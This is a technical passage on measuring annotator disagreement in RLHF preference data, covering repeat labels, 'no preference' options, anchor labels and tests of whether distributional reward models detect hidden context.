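The calculations so far treat each vote as a draw from a distribution and don't distinguish variation between people from variation within one person. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) examine what anonymous votes can show about this distinction, without making assumptions about scores or bell curves.

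In their model, an annotator's answer to a pair counts as +1 if she prefers A, −1 if she prefers B and 0 if she has no preference. If she could answer afresh many times, her answers would have some average m. An annotator who always prefers A has m = 1, and one who wavers evenly has m = 0. Three quantities then describe the pair:

- μ is the average of m over all annotators.
- τ is the variance of m between annotators, which measures persistent disagreement.
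- α is the share of answers that express no preference.

Most labelling software makes annotators choose A or B. Saravanan and colleagues assume that annotators without a preference then toss a fair coin, so the share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2. They prove that a given vote share is compatible with every non-negative τ and α that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

and with no others. For an even split, μ is 0, and the extremes are very different:

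| What produces the 50–50 vote | τ | α | One annotator's two answers differ | Would say "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every annotator wavers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The theorem applies to any test that uses only anonymous forced choices. If two situations produce the same vote shares, such a test will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, which is no better than tossing a coin. The limit holds for any number of votes, and for a whole data set if the shares match on every pair.

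A distributional reward model can assign a spread to each response only by adding assumptions that connect one pair with another, such as independent draws from normal distributions. Even if those assumptions hold, the source of the variation remains unknown. A fresh draw for each vote could represent a different annotator or the same annotator in a different mood, so the predicted spread mixes persistent disagreement between annotators with momentary inconsistency within each one.

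Annotators with no preference may not choose as evenly as a fair coin would. If 40% of annotators have no preference and three-quarters of those pick whichever response appears first, the first response will get 60% of the votes when everyone else splits evenly. Saravanan and colleagues show that when the size of such a bias is unknown, the votes don't even determine μ. Developers can remove this particular bias from the average by randomising which response appears first.

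### Asking the same annotator twice

To separate stable differences from wavering, a developer can show some annotators the same pair again. Two different annotators may disagree because their views differ or because they waver, but one annotator contradicts herself only because she wavers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates is exactly half of the persistent disagreement:

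τ = 2 × (D_different − D_same)

Here D_different is the chance that labels from two annotators conflict, and D_same is the chance that two labels from one annotator conflict.

If 60% of votes favour A, two random annotators disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If annotators contradict themselves 10% of the time, then τ = 2 × (0.48 − 0.10) = 0.76. The total variance of the labels is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, so stable differences between annotators account for 79% of it. These numbers would fit a population where 61% of annotators prefer A, 39% prefer B, and everyone chooses their favourite 95% of the time. If annotators contradicted themselves 48% of the time, τ would be zero, and stable differences between them could not explain any of the split.

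Repeats put an upper bound on how common hidden ties can be. In the example, α can be at most 1 − 0.04 − 0.76 = 0.20. Repeats don't reveal the ties directly, because an annotator with no preference guesses both times and looks like one who wavers.

Measuring τ for one pair takes many repeats, but its average over a data set can be estimated from only three labels per pair, two from one annotator and one from another. Each pair contributes twice the gap between the rate at which the two annotators disagree and the rate at which the first annotator disagrees with herself. If the first annotator gives the same answer twice and the other disagrees, the contribution is 2 × (1 − 0) = 2. If the first annotator contradicts herself, the third label must match exactly one of her answers, so the contribution is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1. If all three labels agree, it is 0. The average contribution is an unbiased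 estimate of the average τ.

At the example's rates, the first annotator gives the same label twice but another annotator disagrees with her on 43% of pairs, and she contradicts herself on 10%, which gives 2 × 0.43 − 0.10 = 0.76. With 1,000 pairs (3,000 labels), the standard error is about 0.035 if the pairs are independent, and larger if a few annotators provide most of the labels.

Saravanan and colleagues' main estimator would not work with so few labels per pair. It squares the average of the ordinary votes, which makes the estimate of τ too low by (1 − μ²)/n for n votes. At a 60–40 split, the error is 0.096 with ten votes but 0.96 with one. They also give a corrected version, which needs at least two ordinary votes as well as the repeats.

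These estimates all assume that an annotator's second answer is independent of her first, given her stable views. But she may remember her first answer and repeat it. If every annotator chooses A with a probability of 60%, the true τ is zero. If half of them remember and repeat their first answer, the self-contradiction rate falls from 0.48 to 0.24, and the estimate of τ rises to 0.48. Putting many other pairs and several days between the two showings should reduce this error.

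If the software randomises the display order for each annotator but keeps the same order when she repeats a comparison, annotators who always pick the left-hand response will never contradict themselves. They will disagree with each other half the time, so the estimated τ will be 1 even though nobody has a preference. Randomising the order again for the repeat fixes this.

A long delay also has a drawback, because some hidden context, such as the day of the week, changes over time. If an annotator judges differently on Mondays, or the company revises her instructions between the two showings, her changed answer will count as momentary inconsistency even though a recorded input could explain it. The same happens if she reads a user's ambiguous request differently the second time. A low τ therefore rules out stable differences between annotators as the main cause of a split, but not hidden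 context.

### Letting annotators decline to choose

Ties are easier to measure. If annotators can answer "no preference", the share who do so is α, and μ is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. With this option, a 60–40 vote might become 40% for A, 20% for B and 40% for neither. The value of μ is still 0.2, but the forced vote did not show that two-fifths of the annotators were guessing. τ can therefore be at most 1 − 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.56.

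The extra option alone doesn't show how much of the remaining split is stable. The 60% who chose a response might choose the same one every time, or they might waver. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats and the extra option together determine μ, τ and α, and that neither is enough alone.

An annotator who doesn't choose between two responses may find them equally good or may be unable to compare them. If one button covers both cases, the data show only their total. Saravanan and colleagues show that offering separate answers for ties and for incomparable responses recovers the share of each. This distinction is useful in a search for hidden context because "equally good" suggests that nothing is missing, while "I can't tell without knowing what the user wanted" comes close to identifying the missing input.

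If annotators see the pair twice and can decline to choose each time, a developer can also see whether the same people decline both times. The model also gives the covariance between declining and preferring A. A developer could learn, for instance, that annotators who tend to decline also lean towards B when they do choose, so a forced vote would mix their guesses with their real opinions.

These calculations assume that the extra button only records preferences annotators would have without it. In practice, the button may change their behaviour, since pressing "no preference" takes less effort than reading two long responses.

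### How many labels one pair needs

Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how many labels would guarantee that every pair falls on the correct side of a threshold for τ and a threshold for α. The number per pair is

(K / Γ²) × ln(6Q / δ)

where Q is the number of pairs, δ is the accepted chance of any mistake, and Γ is the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold. K is 128 for ordinary votes, 32 for repeats and 2 for votes with a "no preference" option.

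Their synthetic test uses 360 pairs, with both thresholds set at 0.15. The true values of τ and α are 0.02 or 0.35, so Γ is 0.13. For a 5% chance of any mistake, the formula requires, for each pair, about 81,000 ordinary votes, 20,000 repeats and 1,300 votes with the extra option. If each repeat counts as two labels, the total is about 44 million labels.

The test used 512 ordinary votes per pair and between 2 and 64 of each of the other two kinds. According to the paper, a rule using all three kinds reliably sorted the pairs into those to treat as noise, those to personalise and those that need a further question. A rule using only ordinary votes stayed near chance. The guarantee requires much larger samples than the test used, partly because it covers the worst case and requires all 360 pairs to be sorted correctly at once, whereas the test measured the share sorted correctly.

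Even 64 repeats are few for a single pair. If the vote is even and the true τ is 0.02, the estimate from 64 repeats has a standard error of 0.125 and about a one-in-six chance of exceeding 0.15. With 16 repeats, the chance is about one in four. Reducing the chance to 2% would take roughly 250 repeats. Most developers can afford that for only a handful of pairs, so the three-label design is more practical for a large data set.

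The synthetic annotators were also built to satisfy every assumption, including independent repeats, and the test did not involve training a reward model. The test confirms the algebra and gives a rough idea of the sample sizes needed, but it does not show how consistently people answer.

### Labels against a fixed standard

Repeats and a "no preference" option help explain the vote on a pair, but they don't give different prompts a common scale. Fang and colleagues provide one with anchor labels, each of which records whether a single response is above a fixed quality threshold. They use two thresholds, t₁ and a higher t₂, to sort responses into something like bad, normal and good.

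If a response's utility is normally distributed, the share of labels that put it above a threshold t is Φ((μ − t)/σ), where μ is now the mean utility of the response. Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers for which Φ(z₁) and Φ(z₂) equal the shares above the two thresholds. Solving the two equations gives

σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + σz₁

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of annotators place a response above the lower one and 50% above the higher one, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so σ = 2/1 = 2 and μ = −1 + 2 × 1 = 1. These are the values for the divisive response *a* in the previous section. For response *b*, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the shares would be 99.9% and 16%. Neither estimate requires annotators to compare responses.

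The shares have to be fairly precise. If 100 annotators judge response *a* against both thresholds, the standard error of σ is about 0.3. All 100 would most likely place response *b* above the lower threshold, which would make z₁ infinite and the estimated spread zero.

Fang and colleagues note that extreme thresholds carry little information for this reason, and that thresholds too close together give nearly the same information. Their method trains a network on comparisons and anchor labels together, so it can combine evidence from similar responses and doesn't need many labels on each one. Their bound on the network's error depends on the size of the smaller data set, so even millions of comparisons cannot make up for too few anchor labels.

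Anchors solve the problem of separate scales only if the thresholds stay the same across prompts. An annotator who marks a response as "good for such a hard question" is changing the threshold with the prompt, so each prompt again has its own shift and scale. The instructions should describe a standard that applies to every prompt, such as whether the annotator would send the response to a user without changes.

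In simulations with known means and spreads, Fang and colleagues trained small networks on 10,000 examples and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The networks trained with anchors recovered both the means and the spreads better than those trained on comparisons alone. They kept their advantage even when the researchers randomly changed 40% of the anchor labels. The anchors in these simulations came from the same utility distributions as the comparisons, as the theory requires.

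In the experiments on real data, Fang and colleagues scored each response with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, or with one of two DeepSeek language models acting as a judge, instead of using human anchors. The judges rated six qualities from 1 to 10, and the ratings were averaged with most weight on following instructions, factual correctness and completeness. They then placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

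This changes the meaning of the spread. The reward model gives a response the same score every time, and the judges ran at temperature 0, a setting that removes nearly all randomness from their answers. Each response therefore always falls on the same side of a threshold, however much people disagree about it. The anchors would push the network's spreads towards zero if it could predict the scores perfectly, but it represents some responses alike even though their scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The network therefore learns from the anchors how unpredictable the judge's scores are, and from the human comparisons how much people vary. Its predicted spread mixes the two, so a response that divides people may look uncontroversial if the judge always gives it a middling score.

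Better accuracy doesn't show that the spread can be read, because accuracy depends only on which response has the higher mean. After training on MultiPref, a reward model with 3 billion parameters chose the better response on 82.1% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard benchmark, with Skywork anchors and 73.2% without them. The Skywork model alone scores 93.1%, so the trained model may simply have learned some of the Skywork model's judgement of quality.

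If the spread is to describe people, the anchor labels should come from the same population as the comparisons, and different annotators should judge the same or similar responses. Some existing data may work. For example, a developer could turn the human ratings in HelpSteer2 into anchors by checking whether each rating reaches the middle of the scale and whether it reaches the top.

### What to record

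Saravanan and colleagues suggest keeping ordinary votes as the main source of data and collecting richer labels on a smaller subset. A developer should choose that subset at random, because averages from hand-picked pairs wouldn't apply to the rest. Some of the most useful information costs almost nothing to keep but is impossible to recover later:

- An anonymous ID for the annotator behind every label. Without it, nobody can match repeats or notice that the same people favour short answers across many pairs.
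- The exact version of the instructions, including the objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.
- The date and time of each label, so that changes over time don't pass for inconsistency.
- The order in which the annotator saw the two responses, randomised for every showing.
- Every individual vote, with its strength, and not just the majority. Fang and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each response and discarded evenly split pairs. Such pairs may be the most divisive in the data, so a search for hidden context should keep them.
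- Separate answers for "equally good" and "cannot say", with space for a reason.
- Repeats on the random subset, with two labels from one annotator and at least one from another. The second showing should come days later and among other pairs, and the record should mark it as a repeat.
- At least four responses to some prompts, with every response compared with every other by many annotators.
- Anchor labels from the same pool of annotators, on the same kinds of response, with two thresholds that apply to every prompt.

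## Testing the detector on known context

An investigator can test whether predicted spread reveals hidden context by hiding a known factor from the reward model and checking whether the spread is wide where that factor matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this twice in 2023, first with invented utilities and then with the labelling objective in HH-RLHF. Other researchers have instead taken pairs or responses that several annotators had judged and checked whether a model could predict which ones the annotators disagreed on. Researchers can run this second test without knowing why the annotators disagreed, but it doesn't identify the cause.

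### An invented utility function

In the first test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each alternative is a number *a* between 0 and 1, and the hidden variable *z* is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Below 0.8, the utility of *a* is *a*. From 0.8 upwards, it is 2*a* if *z* is 1 and 0 if *z* is 0. The expected utility is therefore *a* for every alternative, but the standard deviation jumps from 0 to 0.8 when *a* reaches 0.8 and rises to 1 when *a* is 1.

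Hidden context badly distorts the ranking here. An alternative just below 0.8 has an average win rate of 90%, while one just above 0.8 has a rate of 45%. Even the alternative with the highest expected utility, *a* = 1, wins only 55% of the time. A model that ranks by Borda count therefore ranks *a* = 1 equal to *a* = 0.45. The ordinary reward model's scores closely followed the Borda count, while DPL correctly gave the alternatives above 0.8 a high variance.

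DPL succeeded even though it assumes that the two utilities in a comparison are drawn independently, which was false here because both depend on the same *z*. When both alternatives are above 0.8, the higher one wins 75% of the time, but with independent draws it would win 62.5% of the time.

In other ways, the test was easy. All the alternatives belonged to one set, so there were no separate prompts with separate scales. A single binary variable caused all the spread, and its effect was either absent or very large. Fang and colleagues set a harder task in the simulation where anchor labels improved the estimates. In that simulation, the true standard deviation varied smoothly between 0.01 and 3 and depended on both the prompt and the response.

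*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) built four types of annotator into its data, each with a different reward distribution. DPL captured the resulting uncertainty but did not locate the four peaks. The mean-and-variance version of DPL cannot locate them.

### Hiding the objective in HH-RLHF

The second test used real conversations. Siththaranjan and colleagues pooled the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, withheld the objective and looked at how DPL's output changed.

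At first they used the original labels and found that a model trained on the pooled data could infer the objective from the prompt, even though the objective was not a recorded input. Most prompts in the helpfulness set were harmless questions or requests, while most of those in the harmlessness set were meant to provoke harmful behaviour. The model therefore scored responses to harmless prompts by helpfulness and responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness.

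To hide the objective properly, the researchers relabelled a random half of the data set with the opposite objective. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 for the new labels and based its instructions on those for the original annotators. For harmlessness, they asked GPT-3.5 which response was more harmful and reversed its answer. After relabelling, a question about baking might have a harmlessness label and a request for help with a burglary might have a helpfulness label, so the prompt no longer revealed the objective.

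They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. For both versions of DPL, the explained share r² was lowest when the model had to learn from both objectives at once:

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

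The amount of training doesn't explain the drop. The single-objective models went through their data twice and the combined model once, so all of them took roughly the same number of training steps.

However, the relabelling hid the labeller as well as the objective. In the combined data, a harmless question has either a helpfulness label from a person or a harmlessness label from GPT-3.5. Even with the same objective, GPT-3.5 agreed with the original human labels only 63% of the time, which is similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators when Anthropic built the data set. Differences between human and machine judgement may therefore account for part of the drop in r². A researcher could measure that part by replacing half of the labels with GPT-3.5's labels for the *same* objective and seeing how far r² falls.

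These r² values describe whole data sets, and the evidence for individual responses is thinner. Siththaranjan and colleagues give one example, a request for an article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model assigned the compliant response a higher mean than the refusal but also a higher variance, as one would expect if the two objectives conflict. Scoring responses by a low quantile of their distributions also made the models prefer unsafe responses less often, which suggests that those responses had wide spreads. Neither result measures how often a wide spread marks a real conflict between the objectives.

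### Why no fixed r² indicates hidden context

The value 0.53 appears twice in the table, once for the combined data and once for the harmlessness data alone. A threshold that flags the combined data would also flag the harmlessness data, so no single threshold works for both versions of DPL.

The training settings contribute to the difference between versions. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that categorical DPL trained more stably with a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The bonus favours wide distributions regardless of how much annotators agree, so it tends to lower r².

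Even with one version and fixed settings, r² depends on how often the hidden factor applies. Suppose half of the responses are like the full answer to a dangerous question in the earlier example, averaging +2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, with a variance of 1 around each average. The other half are refusals, with the two averages reversed.

| Share of labels for harmlessness | Variance of the means | Average variance | r² |
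|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 3.24 | 1.76 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 1.44 | 3.56 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The two objectives conflict equally strongly in every row, but r² ranges from 0.8 to 0. A factor that reverses one label in twenty could still leave an r² of 0.65, which is higher than the r² for helpfulness labels alone under categorical DPL.

The single-objective sets also contain some hidden context. The r² of 0.77 for harmlessness might reflect more disagreement about harm than about helpfulness, or only that the responses were closer in quality.

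An investigator can therefore use r² only to compare models trained with the same settings, mix of prompts and version of DPL. She would train one model on data where the suspected factor varies and another on data where it is fixed. She must already suspect a factor to do this, so r² is better for confirming a guess than for making one. She should also repeat the training with several random seeds to see how much r² varies by chance, since the published table gives only one value for each combination.

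### Predicting which pairs divide annotators

Zhang and colleagues tested detection on individual pairs. They worked with the creators of two public data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to release every annotator's labels. Earlier releases had only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. HelpSteer2 records ratings, so the researchers counted a one-point difference between two responses as a slight preference and a difference of two or more points as a significant one.

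A pair counts as diverging if annotators disagreed on which response was better, unless all the labels were ties or slight preferences. This definition covers 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The detection test used a stricter definition that requires a significant preference in each direction. It covers 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The test measured AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random true case above a random non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For ordinary reward models, the detector was the reward margin, and a smaller margin counted as a sign of disagreement. Each data set provided 500 test pairs. Skywork and Nemotron are larger published reward models, which Zhang and colleagues tested only on MultiPref because both had been trained on HelpSteer2. The other models are based on Llama-3-8B.

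| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression on majority labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
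| Regression on all ratings | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean-and-variance, DPL's loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, Kullback–Leibler loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-level rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing, probably because of ties. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 79% when annotators agreed on a winner, but 66% when most of them called a tie. Since the model's margins on diverging pairs resemble those on pairs with an agreed winner, a rule that flags small margins tends to flag ties before diverging pairs.

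All the distributional models did better than guessing, but not by much. If true cases are as common in the test sets as in the full data, the sets have only about 55 and 75 of them, and each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. The difference between 0.573 and 0.582 could therefore easily be chance, though the difference between 0.458 and 0.615 is probably real.

This test may understate how well DPL's loss works. The model trained with it chose the better response only 53% of the time on MultiPref, so something probably went wrong in training. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' HH-RLHF experiment, mean-and-variance DPL was about as accurate on helpfulness as an ordinary model (68.4% against 68.2%). Fang and colleagues trained a model on MultiPref with essentially the same loss and no anchors, and it scored 73.2% on RewardBench, slightly above their Bradley–Terry model's 71.7%.

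The AUROCs for the mean-and-variance models also don't measure the spread alone, because the detection score includes the gap between the means. The spread probably provides most of the signal, since small gaps didn't help in the ordinary models.

### What a reviewer would find among the flagged pairs

An AUROC doesn't directly show how many of the flagged pairs are true cases. To estimate this, suppose that the detector's scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation for cases and non-cases. If the two averages are d standard deviations apart, then

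AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

An AUROC of 0.615 gives d = 0.41. If a reviewer accepts false alarms on 10% of the non-cases, the cut-off must be 1.28 standard deviations above the non-cases' average score. The detector then flags 1 − Φ(1.28 − 0.41) = 19% of the true cases.

Of 1,000 pairs from MultiPref, about 110 are true cases and 890 are not. The detector flags 21 of the true cases and 89 of the others, so 19% of the flagged pairs are true cases. (This matches the share of cases found only because the number of flags happens to equal the number of cases.) A random sample of 110 pairs would contain about 12 true cases. The same calculation for each distributional model gives:

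| Model and data | AUROC | True cases in the data | True cases among flagged pairs | Found per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL's loss, MultiPref | 0.549 | 11% | 14% | 15 of 110 |
| Kullback–Leibler loss, MultiPref | 0.615 | 11% | 19% | 21 of 110 |
| DPL's loss, HelpSteer2 | 0.573 | 15% | 21% | 23 of 150 |
| Kullback–Leibler loss, HelpSteer2 | 0.582 | 15% | 22% | 24 of 150 |
| Rating classifier, HelpSteer2 | 0.648 | 15% | 29% | 34 of 150 |

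A stricter cut-off raises these shares but finds fewer cases. If the detectors flagged only 1% of non-cases, true cases would make up 26% of the pairs flagged by the Kullback–Leibler model on MultiPref and 39% of those flagged by the classifier. The detectors would flag only 12 and 14 of every 1,000 pairs, respectively. At the original 10% false-alarm rate, the AUROC would have to be 0.94 on MultiPref or 0.85 on HelpSteer2 for half of the flagged pairs to be true cases.

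Real scores may not be normally distributed, and if the highest scores are unusually reliable, the flagged pairs could include more true cases. Some of the false alarms would also interest a reviewer, because another 28% of MultiPref pairs diverge under the looser definition. But most true cases go unflagged in every row of the table, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that the unflagged pairs are free of disagreement.

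### Comparing the spread with repeated ratings

Wang and colleagues compared their diffusion reward model's output with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings. For helpfulness, 43% of responses had ratings at least two points apart, and 24% had both low and high ratings.

The comparison used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of rating points that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For helpfulness, the predicted and human distributions were 0.80 apart on average, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that gave every response the same overall distribution of ratings. For correctness, the distances were 0.85 and 1.02.

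The diffusion model also beat the baseline for helpfulness on Jensen–Shannon divergence and L1 distance, which compare the probabilities at each rating without considering how far apart the ratings are. For correctness, it did slightly worse than the baseline, which ignores the response, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.251 against 0.224 and an L1 distance of 1.006 against 0.994.

A lower distance may also come from better averages rather than better spreads. The other two baselines were a single normal distribution for all responses and a prediction of one value. None of the three baselines gave each response its own average with a constant spread, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

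The number of peaks is a more direct test. The model's output had several peaks for 56% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by two or more points, compared with 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one. Wang and colleagues do not report an AUROC, but if having several peaks is treated as a yes-or-no flag for disagreement, the AUROC is the average of the share of disagreements flagged and the share of other responses left unflagged, or (0.56 + 0.62) / 2 = 0.59. This is close to the AUROCs of Zhang and colleagues, although the model and the definition of disagreement are different. Of the flagged responses, 53% would have ratings at least two points apart, compared with 43% of all responses.

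Studies outside reward modelling have also found a weak signal. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) trained models to predict how much annotators' ratings of a text vary. Predicted variance rose with actual variance, but the predictions clustered in the middle of the range and barely separated moderate from high disagreement. Models trained on the full distribution of ratings often ranked the texts better than models trained only on the variance. The variance-only models may have fitted noise. The rating classifier, which has the highest AUROC in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, also learns the full distribution.

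*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured the spread of ratings from language models prompted to judge responses. On 1,000 examples from HelpSteer2, the standard deviation of the judge's ratings correlated weakly with that of the human ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and not at all for complexity and verbosity. The judge's average spread was similar for all five qualities, so the difference was not due to greater certainty about complexity and verbosity.

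Predicted spread can also partly measure quality. When Fang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on HelpSteer2 without anchors, its predicted means and standard deviations correlated strongly. Choosing the responses with the widest spreads would then mostly select from one end of the quality scale. Anchor labels weakened the correlation. Some of the correlation may be real, because people may disagree more about responses of a certain quality. An investigator should therefore check whether the spread still predicts disagreement among responses with similar means.

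The distributional reward models in all these tests had 8 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model might predict disagreement better, but it might also infer more of the missing context from the prompt.

### From disagreement to a missing factor

The tests on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 show that disagreement between annotators is partly predictable from the prompt and the responses. They don't show that a particular missing factor caused the disagreement, because neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues withheld a known factor from their models.

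Some of the disagreement might disappear if the same annotators labeled the pairs again. If all annotators prefer the same response but each picks the other one by mistake 10% of the time, four annotators will split on 34% of pairs. The stricter definition of a diverging pair is harder to meet by accident, since somebody must mistakenly mark the worse response as significantly better. Saravanan and colleagues' formula for persistent disagreement requires the rate at which annotators contradict themselves, which can't be measured in either data set because the labels on each pair come from different people.

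*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each annotator in MultiPref. The average is 0.646, and most annotators score between 0.5 and 0.8, which the paper describes as better than random. These scores could mean that many of the splits are noise, but an annotator with consistent, unusual tastes might also appear unreliable because the method treats the scores as a measure of competence.

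Noise in the labels also makes a detector look worse than it is. Suppose 70% of the pairs labelled as true cases are really divisive, 10% of the other pairs are too, and the detector can't predict which pairs are mislabelled. The measured AUROC's distance above 0.5 is then 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 times the true distance, so a measured 0.615 would mean a true value of 0.69.

The spread may also reflect how hard a question is for the model. Wang and colleagues used their model to choose the best of several answers to maths problems and discarded the 30% of choices where the predicted distributions of the top two answers overlapped most. Accuracy on the rest was 57.0%, compared with 50.8% overall. The correct answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on who is judging, so overlap here probably means that the model can't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

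Even when a spread comes from stable differences between annotators, it doesn't show which annotators share preferences. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that DPL averages over the hidden context separately for each response, so it can't track annotators whose views persist across comparisons. The same half of the annotators might prefer short answers on every pair, or a different half might prefer them each time. DPL could output the same spreads in both cases, but recording who gave each label would explain the spreads only in the first case.

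A stronger test would combine a known factor with pair-by-pair detection. People would label a sample of HH-RLHF pairs for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers would train DPL on one randomly chosen label per pair, leaving the objective out of the training data. They could then compute the AUROC of the spread for finding pairs whose two labels conflict. If the missing objective caused the spread, adding it as an input should narrow the spread much more on those pairs than on the others.

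## Ruling out false alarms

A reward model can predict a wide spread even when no input is missing. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that when a network outputs a mean and a variance, the variance is fitted to the mean's whole prediction error, so all of that error is counted as aleatoric. Inconsistent annotators add to this error, but so do too little data, a misread prompt and a training run that went wrong.

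An investigator can test for each of these causes. She should also run every test on a random sample of unflagged pairs, because a detector picks out extreme values and some of those are extreme by chance, so flagged pairs will tend to look less extreme on a second measurement even if context is missing.

### Annotators who change their answers

In PRISM, a data set of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator rated the same exchange three times. The user wrote "Hello", the chatbot offered to help, and the ratings were 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A model trained on such ratings would give a plain greeting a wide spread that no recorded input could narrow. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who found this case, sort annotators' answers into four categories in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*:

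| Category | Origin of the answer | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference but had to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | She formed a view on the spot from whatever came to mind | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | She misread the task or did not read it | Fix the task or screen annotators |
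| Genuine preference | She has real values or tastes, perhaps not fully formed | Train on it |

They propose four consistency checks. The first three test whether an annotator gives the same answer when an item is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its responses in a different order. The fourth tests whether her answers to related items are consistent with each other.

In PRISM, the same annotator's scores for near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 comparisons. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording. An annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

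Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator changed their rating of identical content by at least 15 points. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures cover only ratings that changed, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depends partly on the content, because a non-attitude is defined as an answer about something that gives no basis for a preference.

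Removing inconsistent annotators can change the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to judge more permissively. A ceiling effect could contribute, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

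Researchers can test flagged pairs by asking some annotators to label them again and applying the repeat-label formula. If two annotators disagree on 40% of the pairs and one annotator contradicts her own earlier label on 35%, stable differences between annotators explain only (40 − 35) / 40, or about an eighth, of the disagreement.

Repeats cannot detect annotators who interpret the instructions differently but consistently. One may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. For someone looking for hidden context, this is a true alarm because the missing input is the meaning of "helpful", though Ghafouri and colleagues treat it as a measurement flaw.

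### Near-ties forced into a choice

Two correct answers to a factual question may differ only in punctuation. If annotators must choose one, their votes will split about evenly, and a distributional model can fit an even split with equal means or very wide spreads.

The investigator can show the flagged pair to new annotators and offer a "no preference" option. If most choose it, the pair is not divisive, although people may still disagree about each response on its own. The two lock-picking explanations in the earlier example tied because the same people disliked both.

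We can test each response separately by comparing it with a clearly worse one. In the earlier examples, the divisive response *a* had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while *c* had a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Against a response with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, *a* would win 83% of the time and *c* 99%. In 20 votes each, *a* would lose about three times and *c* would probably never lose.

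### Too little data

Training does little to constrain the variance a reward model predicts for unfamiliar inputs, so that variance depends on how the network extrapolates. If a data set contains 60,000 English prompts and a few hundred Welsh ones, the model may give Welsh responses a wide spread because it hasn't yet learned to distinguish good ones from bad.

To check whether a shortage of data is causing the spread, the investigator can train on half of the data and then on all of it, and compare the spreads on a common scale. If the part of the variance due to the shortage is inversely proportional to the amount of data, doubling the data halves that part. A fall in total variance from 5 to 3 would then mean that the shortage accounted for 4 of the original 5, and that more data would not remove the other 1. If the variance fell only to 4.8, more data would not remove 4.6 of it. Neural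 networks often improve more slowly than this, so a small fall doesn't rule out a shortage. The extra data must also resemble the flagged prompts, since more English comparisons may not help with Welsh.

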